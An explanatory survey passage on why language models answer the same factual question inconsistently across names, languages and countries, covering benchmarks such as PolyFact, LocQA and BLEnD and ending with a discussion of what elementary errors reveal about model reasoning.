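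Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when he was called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It gave the right birthplace for the novelist J. M. Coetzee with or without the full stops in his name. Small spelling differences like this seldom changed whether an answer was right, but pseudonyms, birth names and abbreviations did so much more often. Initialisms such as NYT for The New York Times were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent, but even GPT-4o-mini answered some questions correctly under only one name.

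In a pilot test, Pythia-12B answered 14,489 pairs of questions, each pair asking about the same subject under two names. It answered only one of the two questions correctly in 23.7% of the pairs. The correct answer came under the official title in 2,821 of these pairs and under the other name in 608. For example, the model answered baseball when asked about José García Castro's sport, but correctly answered soccer when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

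Wikipedia chooses its titles for human readers, so the official title is not always the name that appears with a fact in training text. Some of the 608 right answers may also be luck, because a model that guesses "soccer" for any athlete will often be correct.

A model that hasn't learned that Jack Back is David Guetta can't use what it knows about Guetta to answer questions about Jack Back. It is missing a fact, rather than failing to combine facts it has. Pythia-12B often seemed to be missing facts of this kind. When Nishida and colleagues asked it whether two names referred to the same thing, as in "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", it scored 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

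However, accuracy under a given name also correlated, though weakly, with how often the training text mentioned the person or thing under any name. This suggests that some of what a model learns under one name carries over to the others.

### The same question in several languages

Translation changes almost every word of a question. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) collected 58,807 facts from Wikidata and wrote a four-option question about each in 12 languages. They set aside 2,039 of these facts to test two models with 7 billion weights each, the mainly English OLMo 2 and the multilingual Qwen 2.5.

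OLMo's accuracy averaged 46.7% in nine languages with plenty of training text and 37.5% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Qwen's averaged 54.2% and 42.3%, respectively. The share of facts that a model got right in all 12 languages was only 1.7% for OLMo and 5.3% for Qwen.

These figures are low partly because a model had to be right in all 12 languages. If its results in each language were independent, it would manage this for fewer than one fact in a thousand. Both models did far better than that, partly because some facts are easier than others in every language. Multiple choice also understates the differences between languages. On another test, where models had to write the answer, OLMo scored 62.9% in English and 7.9% in Arabic.

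*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models on 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. For 52% of the questions, on average, a model answered correctly in some languages but not in others.

That 52% seems to show a great deal of inconsistency, but guessing could produce it. Each question has four options, so the chance that a model guessing independently in six languages gets a mixed result is:

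1 − 0.75⁶ − 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.82

If a model knew 30% of the answers in every language and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be about 48%, close to the real average, and about 57% of its results (0.7 × 0.82) would be mixed. Real guesses are not fully independent, because a model may prefer the same wrong option in several languages. Still, we can't conclude from the 52% alone that the models know different things in different languages.

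Results from models trained mainly on one or two languages are better evidence. LLaMmlein, a German model, scored 46% in German and between 36% and 43% in the other languages. Minerva, which was trained on Italian and English, scored 44% to 45% in those two languages and 34% in German. Guessing would not produce higher scores in the training languages. But part of the gap may come from the models understanding some questions less well in other languages, rather than from failing to recall the facts.

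### Reaching a fact through another language

To show that a fact is stored but hard to reach, researchers need a question that a model misses in one language and answers correctly after switching to another. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about things that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. They then asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, these questions in the other languages, without search.

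Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, and going through English raised it by 9. Accuracy rose by 15 points when the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in. This took no more computation than reasoning in the language of the question. The models received no new information, so they must already have stored many of the facts they had missed.

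The change of language probably accounts for most of the 15-point gain. Models that were only told to use the fact's original language got 51.0% right, compared with 53.1% for those that also thought about the fact's origin. Thinking about the origin might help in any language, so it may account for some of the gain.

In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied two models made up of thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it didn't. When they switched off about 20 of some 6,000 experts, the model stopped answering correctly in more than 40% of cases. This suggests that some languages activate the experts that help recall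 a fact and others don't. But the model often still answered correctly, so recall must also depend on other parts of the network.

Sometimes a model computes the answer but fails to give it in the right language. Von Rad and colleagues applied the logit lens, which Vogel used on the seahorse emoji, to a Spanish question whose answer was London. In the later layers, OLMo ranked "London" high but the Spanish name, "Londres", low. This is a single example, but it shows that a wrong answer in Spanish need not mean the model lacks the fact.

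### How names line up across languages

The London example suggests that a model needs to link the names for the same thing in different languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, call this link entity alignment. They tested it by having 12 models translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. They also asked about the facts themselves and measured the consistency of each pair of languages:

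consistency = facts right in both languages ÷ facts right in at least one

If a model gets 60 facts right in German and 50 in French, with 40 right in both, it gets 70 right in at least one language. Its consistency is 40 ÷ 70, or 57%.

Language pairs with better translations of the names in the questions had higher consistency, with correlations above 0.7 in every model. When a model could translate neither the name in the question nor the answer in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

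However, good alignment does not ensure that a model gets a fact right in both languages. The largest Gemma model could translate at least one of the names for more than 99% of the facts, but it got only 64% of the facts right in both languages. A fact counted as aligned if just one translation out of four succeeded, so the 99% is a lenient measure of alignment. The model may also not have known some of the facts in any language.

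Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding the English name to the question. For example, they changed "フランス", the Japanese name for France, to "フランス (France)" and left the rest of the question in Japanese. Across the languages, such additions raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy from 43% to 56% and its consistency from 39% to 55%. The largest Gemma model's consistency rose only from 78% to 83%, probably because it already linked most of the names. The English name contains no information about the answer, so these gains support the idea that poor alignment causes some of the errors.

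### The cost of greater consistency

Adding an English name takes only a few tokens, but someone has to supply the right one. Replacing the original name with the English one worked less well and lowered the smallest OLMo model's consistency from 27% to 24%. Reasoning in another language takes more tokens, and many more if the model tries several languages and then chooses among the answers. Diskind and colleagues also warn that counting a question as solved when any attempt is right can inflate the result, because more attempts produce more lucky answers.

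Training can build the improvement into the model. von Rad and colleagues compared four methods:

- Separate training teaches the right answer in each language on its own.
- Probability matching (DCO) brings the probabilities of the answers closer together across languages.
- English guidance (CM-Align) uses the model's English behaviour as a guide for the other languages.
- Joint rewards (a version of GRPO) reward right answers and add a bonus when all 12 languages are right.

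The table shows the change in percentage points. "Written answers" refers to questions without answer options in seven of the training languages. The last column covers a harder test of general knowledge in the nine languages with plenty of training text.

| Method | OLMo, right in all 12 | OLMo, written answers | Qwen, right in all 12 | Qwen, written answers | Qwen, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
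| Separate training | +0.1 | +1.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Probability matching | +4.7 | +6.3 | +6.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| English guidance | +2.6 | +11.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 | −2.0 |
| Joint rewards | +0.2 | +8.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 | −0.6 |

Separate training raised OLMo's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by about 4 points but hardly changed the share of facts it got right in every language. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more consistent. Probability matching improved consistency the most, but it did not improve Qwen's written answers. Even with this method, Qwen got only about 12% of the facts right in all 12 languages.

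Extra training on translated texts lowered the accuracy of written answers in the seven languages by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen.

### Real inconsistency and random variation

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question, because chat systems usually choose each token partly at random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right in English and the same chance in Swahili. If we ask once in each language, the probability that one answer is right and the other wrong is:

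2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The model's answers in the two languages would seem to disagree 42% of the time, even though it is equally reliable in both. By contrast, a model that is right all ten times in English and never in Swahili has a real inconsistency.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that answers vary much more from run to run in languages with less training text. A test that asks each question once may therefore exaggerate how inconsistent a model is in those languages. Always taking the most probable answer removes the randomness, but a trivial change of wording can still change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

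A better test is to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often each answer appears. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, did this with four models in six languages, taking ten answers at each of two levels of randomness. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions, the average distance between languages was 0.13 for capital cities and 0.41 for people's occupations. Two batches of answers in the same language would also differ a little, so a distance between languages is evidence of inconsistency only if it is clearly larger than the distance within each language.

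Even a large, repeatable difference may not be an error. Many people have more than one occupation, and some have two nationalities, so a question about either can have more than one correct answer. A model that prefers one answer in English and another in German may know both and only have a different default in each language. Manev found support for this in Gemma 3. Telling the model, in English, to answer as someone from the other language's culture usually moved its answers towards those it gave in that language. For other questions, the correct answer depends on the country, so a model that always gives the same answer will be wrong for some users.

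## Conventions that differ from country to country

The right answer to "What is the national emergency phone number?" depends on the country. It is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico, so asking in Spanish doesn't show which one applies. The days of the weekend, the start of the fiscal year, the legal drinking age and the units on a thermometer also vary by locale (a country or region with its own conventions). Within one locale, such a question usually has a right answer, set by law, an official body or common practice.

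If a model gives 911 to someone in Spain, it may lack the Spanish number, or it may wrongly default to another country. Either error can do harm. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which most of the chatbots tested gave American emergency numbers when a user wrote about suicide without mentioning a location.

Naming the country in the question helps to tell the two errors apart. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but most pumpkins in Japan are green. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, so it already had the fact. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

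### Questions that name no country

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test of such defaults. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, on topics from the shape of a stop sign to whether drivers may turn right on a red light. Bilingual annotators translated the questions and wrote the correct answers for 49 locales, 2,156 in all. Spanish has 20 locales, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. A country counts once for each of its languages, so Switzerland appears under both French and German.

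No question names a country, so the language is the only clue to the country. The translators had to avoid words that would add another. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" means the Israeli one.

Mor-Lan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no further instructions. Another model picked out the answers that each response gave as correct, and it agreed with human judgments in 92% of 80 sampled cases. The researchers then measured how strongly each model leaned towards American answers:

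US bias = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions where the response includes the US answer. The expected share is the proportion of local answers that match the US answer. Subtracting the expected share matters because many local conventions are the same as the US ones. For example, LocQA gives Indonesia's drinking age as 21, the same as in the United States.

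Suppose there were only four questions in Spanish and two locales, Spain and Mexico:

| Question | US answer | Spain | Mexico | Share of locales that match the US | Model's response | Includes US answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 911 | 0.5 | 911 | Yes |
| Currency | Dollar | Euro | Peso | 0 | Euro | No |
| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | Octagon | Octagon | 1 | Octagon | Yes |
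| Drinking age | 21 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18, or 21 in the US | Yes |

The expected share is (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.375, and the observed share is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The model's US bias is therefore 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. For the real score, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the bias for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results.

The measure can also give a model a higher bias score for listing several correct local answers, even if the model doesn't favour the United States. In this example, the answer "112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico" would have been completely right, but it would have counted as including the US answer, against an expected share of only 0.5. This problem can't arise in languages with a single locale, such as Japanese.

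### How often models gave American answers

Across the 32 models, the average US bias was 0.24. The US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses that leaned on the United States into several types, of which three were common:

- Intrusion (17.5% of all responses) adds the US answer to a correct local one. A Korean question about "my" international phone code got a list with Korea's +82 first, followed by +1 for the US and Canada.
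- Selection (8.7%) picks the local answer that matches the US one when others are equally valid, such as answering a Spanish question about the emergency number with only "911".
- Erasure (6.5%) replaces the local answer altogether. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution, 17 September 1787.

Only erasure is clearly a mistake. The model had no information about which country the Korean speaker was in, so a list of codes was a reasonable reply, although the choice of countries may still show a bias. "911" is the correct emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain. Most of the bias score therefore comes from responses that are acceptable to at least some users.

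The bias toward US answers was strongest on questions about the state and the country, which include currencies, plugs and phone codes. Among models trained to follow instructions, the US answer appeared in 41% of responses to these questions, although only 10% of the local answers matched it. On questions about law, the US answer appeared in 59% of responses and matched 54% of the local answers. Because the US and local answers were so often the same, the small difference doesn't mean that the models know foreign law well.

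A model can also lower its score by giving no definite answer, though that may be the best response to an ambiguous question if the model explains that the answer depends on the country. In 18.2% of responses from models trained to follow instructions, the judging model found neither a correct local answer nor the US one. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left these responses out, the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar.

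### Large countries and small ones

Many countries share a language, so models also have to choose among them. To see which ones they favoured, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated a second ratio for each locale:

regional bias = locale's share of the model's matching answers ÷ locale's share of the correct answers in LocQA

A ratio above 1 means the models favoured the locale. In Spanish they favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in English they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

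Locales with more speakers tended to score higher, but with diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in speakers was associated with an increase of only 0.19 in the ratio. Even the best-fitting curve explained only 41% of the variation between locales. The amount of text that people in each country publish may matter more, but LocQA did not measure it.

If a model has to guess which country a user is from, the more populous one is a sensible guess. Someone who writes in Spanish is much more likely to be Mexican than Honduran, so the Mexican answer will be right more often. But if the model makes the same guess for everyone, Hondurans get the wrong answer every time. A model can avoid this by asking, or by stating which country its answer is for.

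### The effect of instruction tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The researchers first showed both versions three examples that are true everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4, to help the untuned models answer in the right form. The tuned models consistently had more US bias, but they usually treated countries that share a language more evenly.

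This is probably because tuned models listed more answers per question. Listing several countries makes any one of them less dominant, but the models often chose the United States as an extra example. The models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias (correlation 0.95). Part of this increase may come from the measure itself, since a longer list of correct local answers is more likely to include one that matches the US answer. The link between longer lists and more even treatment was weaker, and with so few models it could be due to chance.

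### Naming the country

LocQA has a control condition that puts the country before the question, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" A model that still answers incorrectly may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned the American answer so strongly that it gives that answer even when the prompt names another country.

Strong models got more than 70% of these questions right. The more accurate the model, the larger the share of its remaining mistakes that contained the US answer (a correlation of 0.64). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models continue to default to American answers as they improve, and not only when they lack the facts.

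The first part of this conclusion needs care, because the US answer can make up a larger share of a model's mistakes even if the model gives it less often. A model that is wrong on 40% of questions and gives the US answer in a tenth of those cases makes the American mistake on 4% of all questions, while a model that is wrong on 10% and gives the US answer in three tenths of those cases makes it on 3%. The second part is also uncertain, because the facts that a strong model still gets wrong are probably the rarest ones, and it may default to the US answer because it hasn't learned them.

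A Portuguese test gives a more direct comparison. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, had students write 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions don't mention Portugal. One asks for the year of the republican revolution, which was 1910 in Portugal, whereas Brazil became a republic in 1889. Branco and colleagues asked language models each question alone and then with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

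| Model | Question alone | Told to assume Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 |
| Sabiá 7B | 8.0 | 27.8 |

Gemini's accuracy more than doubled even though the instruction contained none of the answers, so most of its original mistakes came from its default rather than from missing knowledge. The scores in the first column are low partly because the students were supposed to look for questions that chatbots got wrong.

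Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training for European Portuguese. The version with 70 billion weights scored 14 points higher than Llama when given only the question, but slightly lower when both models were also told the country. The extra training seems to have changed the model's assumptions about the user without adding to its knowledge of Portugal.

Veselovsky and colleagues found similar gaps in a set of two-option questions about matters such as common names and cities. They compared English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" with the same questions in Turkish and no mention of the country. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a multilingual model. Some of this may reflect the model being worse at Bengali rather than a wrong default, because the two versions were in different languages.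 But adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

Naming the locale does not help if the model struggles with the task itself. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, had five small models translate sentences between English and German, where 123,456 in English becomes 123.456 in German. Average accuracy was 50.3% with no locale given and 49.8% when the prompt specified British English and the German of Germany. The target language already determined most of the conventions, and both British and American dates counted as correct. Writing the rules into the prompt raised accuracy only to about 53%.

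### Recognising a user's country without using it

Users often reveal where they are without naming the country. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (a different team from the one behind the SPAN calendar test), studied whether models use such hints. Their dataset, CAPRI, consists of English conversations that end with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The user might mention buying the thermometer from Fnac, a French shop, or give a phone number in the French format. The model then has to answer in units that suit the user. Miao and colleagues graded only the unit, not the number.

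In a separate task, the models had to name the user's country. They were right about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always right after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, and even after two hints they got the units right much less often than the country.

The country works like the linking item in a two-step question, and writing out the steps helped here too. When the prompt told models to work out the user's background before answering, they chose the right units about as often as they guessed the right country, though small models still fell short of that. Llama 3.2 11B often chose the wrong unit even when users stated their country, so it may not have connected countries with their units at all.

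Without any hints, the models' defaults matched different countries. When a model named a country for the user, it most often chose the United States, and Qwen3-VL 32B did so 94% of the time. The models almost always gave prices in dollars, but they mostly gave temperatures, distances and speeds in metric units, which Americans seldom use in daily life. They seemed to have a separate default for each kind of unit rather than one set of defaults for an American user.

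People who took the same test chose suitable units 91% of the time. They had all lived in the country in question, and the researchers had reminded them of it beforehand. A fifth of their conversations instead contained hints that the user was American, and on those they scored 75%. People can also let an expectation override the evidence, so 100% would be too high a standard.

The UK is a hard case even when the country is known. It uses Celsius for temperature and miles per hour for speed, but it mixes systems for distances and room sizes. Miao and colleagues left British distances and sizes out of the test because neither has a single right unit.

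### Where models lack local facts

A test for gaps in knowledge has to name the country, so that the model doesn't have to guess it. BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark, does this with questions about everyday life, such as when people in a particular region usually have dinner. Local people wrote and answered the questions for 16 countries. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to more than 30 pairs of language and culture for an open competition.

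GPT-4.1, the baseline, correctly answered 85.2% of the English short-answer questions about Singapore but only 31.2% of the Arabic ones about Morocco. The table shows how much the language of the question mattered.

| Country | In a local language (%) | In English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 (French) | 67.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 (Japanese) | 54.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 61.4 (Arabic) | 54.4 |
| Ireland | 41.0 (Irish) | 60.0 |
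| Sri Lanka | 38.6 (Tamil) | 47.4 |
| Morocco | 31.2 (Arabic) | 43.4 |

Much of Ireland's low score in the first column comes from the Irish language, since GPT-4.1 did far better when the questions were in English. But even in English, it got only 43.4% of the questions about Morocco right, about half its score for Singapore. So language can't explain the whole difference between countries, and GPT-4.1 probably has less information about daily life in Morocco.

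The automatic marking also lowers the scores, because it mostly requires the same words as an accepted answer, and in some languages words have many forms. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, the checkers scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the automatic marking did. Recognising a local custom among customs from other countries is much easier than supplying it. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% and scored 84.9% for Morocco.

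The competition's best entry for short answers, which looked up cultural information before answering, only matched GPT-4.1's average of 59.5%. These scores come from the newly added datasets, because some models may have trained on the original BLEnD. Entries got perfect or nearly perfect scores on a few of the original datasets, which makes such training more likely.

### Where American defaults come from

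The simplest explanation is that models were trained on more text about the United States than about other countries. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" 113 million times, about twice as often as the other currencies in their test combined. That fits the models' tendency to give prices in dollars.

But frequency does not explain the models' choice of other units. In the same collection, about 70% of mentions of speed used miles per hour or similar units, yet the models preferred kilometres per hour. They may have learned that most countries are metric, or their later training may have favoured metric units.

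In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked for American habits throughout the training process by comparing 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matches in six collections of pretraining text. American forms were also more common than British ones in all 21 datasets for later training, making up 76% of the matches overall.

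The same preference appeared in the models' writing. When asked simply to answer in English, all ten wrote mostly in an American style. Asking for British English reduced this but did not always remove it. GPT-4o's share of American-style answers to encyclopedic questions fell from 79% to 45%. The developer's country seemed to matter little. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its share fell only from 74% to 70%. It also splits these words into tokens exactly as GPT-4 does.

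In five families of models, sentences with British forms of words were harder to predict than the same sentences with American forms, and the difference was larger after later training than before it. This fits LocQA's finding about instruction tuning, though neither study isolated the training step responsible. Spelling is also only indirect evidence about facts, because a page that spells "colour" with a "u" can still give the American drinking age, and many people outside the United States use American spelling.

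Tests can reinforce such defaults if developers use the tests to decide which models are best. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), the same researchers searched 11 well-known text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that follow American or other conventions. American forms made up 62% to 94% of the matches. When spelling was left out, other forms outnumbered American ones in three benchmarks, including the medical benchmark MedQA.

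The researchers also rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, using other valid spellings or formats for dates and times. The test's official scoring had accepted all the original answers as exact matches, but it accepted only 33% of the rewritten ones. The sample was small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result shows that a model can lose points for writing 19:00 instead of 7 pm. This gives developers a reason to train models to use the expected form.

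### Cultural facts that people dispute

One question in BLEnD is what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. No authority has settled the answer, as an official body does when it assigns a country's telephone code. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that such questions have no objectively correct answers. They accept several short answers and, for multiple choice, use the one that local people gave most often. In the newer datasets, that answer could be the view of as few as five people.

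Branco and colleagues argue that these questions ask for generalisations with many exceptions and invite stereotypes. A question written for one country can also make no sense in another. For example, one BLEnD question asks about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate the holiday. Branco and colleagues therefore include only factual questions with a single answer in their own test, such as who was finance minister during the COVID-19 pandemic.

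CulturalBench, an older benchmark, also reported that models often struggled with questions that had several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. When it came out, models scored between 28.7% and 61.5% and people scored 92.4%, but those scores are now out of date.

Official facts can be complicated too, since Canada's drinking age depends on the province and a new law can change a country's retirement age. Some LocQA questions are also closer to BLEnD's, such as one about the most common phone greeting. But a checker can look up the answers to most LocQA questions, so a wrong answer to one of them is stronger evidence of a model error than a wrong answer about nightclubs.

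The difference also affects how well naming the country works. It can only help with a phone code, but it can make open-ended writing more uniform and stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues found this effect when they had models write short stories in several languages, with and without a statement of where the user lived. In one Gemma model, they could instead make the answers more local by shifting the numbers inside the network in a direction that represented local culture. The prompt didn't have to name the country, and the stories stayed as varied as before.

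## What an elementary error shows about a model's reasoning

A common argument starts from errors such as denying in 2026 that next year is 2027. It goes like this:

1. Anyone with structured knowledge of the calendar would answer correctly.
2. The model answers wrongly.
3. So the model lacks structured knowledge of the calendar.
4. So its reasoning on other subjects deserves little trust.

Even the second line needs checking, because an answer such as "911" can be right for some readers and wrong for others. But nobody disputes the error about 2027, so the argument there depends on whether having the knowledge guarantees a right answer, and on how far a gap in one area extends to others.

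### People who know the answer and still miss it

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two". In the Bible, Noah took the animals, and many of the people who answer "two" know this. Psychologists call the mistake the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that in the original 1981 study, people gave such answers to 52.3% of the misleading questions despite knowing the right name. The illusion vanished when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

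Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name. One option was that the question had no answer, and the instructions warned that this would sometimes be correct. In one experiment, 200 people also had to supply the right names afterwards, for example by saying which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Even when they knew the right name, they answered as if the wrong one were correct 52% of the time.

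Financial incentives made little difference. In two of the experiments, some students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 misleading questions, compared with 8.9 for students who had nothing at stake. They skipped more questions but did not get more right. The best explanation seems to be partial matching, in which people stop comparing a question with what they remember once the two are similar enough. On this account, people miss the error when Moses replaces Noah because the two are similar, but notice it when the replacement is Nixon.

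Knowing a fact does not guarantee a right answer, even from people who are trying. Some models made a similar mistake when they accepted a definition with a phrase missing but included that phrase in their own explanation.

The parallel with human error doesn't cover every case. The Moses questions are designed to trick people, but hardly any adult would deny that 2027 comes after 2026. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) separate errors that resemble human biases from errors that people typically avoid because they have basic abilities that models lack. Human fallibility can't excuse the second kind, so the explanation has to come from how models work.

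### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics to language models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while a student who panics may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often ask whether a model has succeeded without competence, but seldom ask whether it has failed despite having it.

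A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. In one experiment, researchers asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences.

A question may also need more computation than the model can do before it answers. One experimental model can repeat part of its computation as often as the researchers choose. It had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model wrongly favoured "jars", and after more repetitions, with the same weights, it favoured "glow sticks".

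Finally, memorised answers can interfere with a rule the model has learned. Small networks trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division first memorised their training examples, then developed a general method. But the memorised answers kept causing errors on new problems until further training removed them. Something similar may happen if a model can add one to 2026 but still answers "No" to "Is 2027 next year?" because "No" is usually right.

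*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that a failure shows a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. For example, the paper treats miscounting the letters in "strawberry" as more like a limit of perception than of thought, because the model receives tokens instead of letters.

If defenders of a model can always blame the circumstances for its errors, no result could show that it lacks an ability, so that explanation needs to be tested. If tokens cause a model to miscount letters, it should count correctly once it has spelled the word out, and DeepSeek-R1 did. A small Llama model did much worse on clock and calendar questions when they were reworded. The limits on its answers can't explain the drop, because they were the same in both tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing a single test does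 not establish an ability either, so successes need the same scrutiny.

### Rules and shortcuts in the same network

Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see whether it uses a rule. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" When the questions covered no more than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of those about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours.

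To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal numbers that represent the sum from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to output February regardless of the question. The model used largely the same few neurons (single units of the network) for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Switching off 28 of them cut its accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

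Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of this work from an AI research company, explains how the addition works. The network does several small sums in parallel, each of which keeps only a remainder. For 6 + 8, these include:

dividing by 2: 0 + 0 = 0

dividing by 5: 1 + 3 = 4

dividing by 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all fit these remainders, but the network also keeps remainders from dividing by larger numbers, such as 20 and 100, which rule out 4 and 24.

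Most of the model's errors came when the answer ran past the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". On questions about months, the model often got the sum right. For twenty months after October, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and the answer is June because 30 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal numbers from wrongly answered questions like this one into an addition prompt, the model output the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases it had applied most of the rule and failed at the last step, so the wrong month alone would understate what it could do.

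Other studies found something less like a rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond to different patterns, such as a number that falls within a certain range. Together the neurons favour the correct answer, 158, though none of them computes it alone. Simple patterns like these described 91% of the most important neurons. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

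The two accounts are more similar than they sound, since both describe many partial calculations that add up to an answer. Whether to call that a rule is partly a matter of taste. The range of inputs it handles matters more, because partial calculations can work very well on familiar inputs and fail on others.

Larger models also combine methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represents Texas and then finds Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using its representation of the state and not just recalling that Dallas goes with Austin.

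The same network can learn rules and memorise facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of English verbs, where a model can learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also memorise that "go" becomes "went". A wrong answer may therefore mean that a model never learned the rule, or that it learned the rule but gave a memorised answer instead or made a mistake in the last step.

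### Errors on facts that the model knows

A more direct way to test the argument is to check whether a model that answers wrongly knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of similar scientists. Each of its 2,925 questions gave a short biography that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. In a simplified example, the question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The models had no web search.

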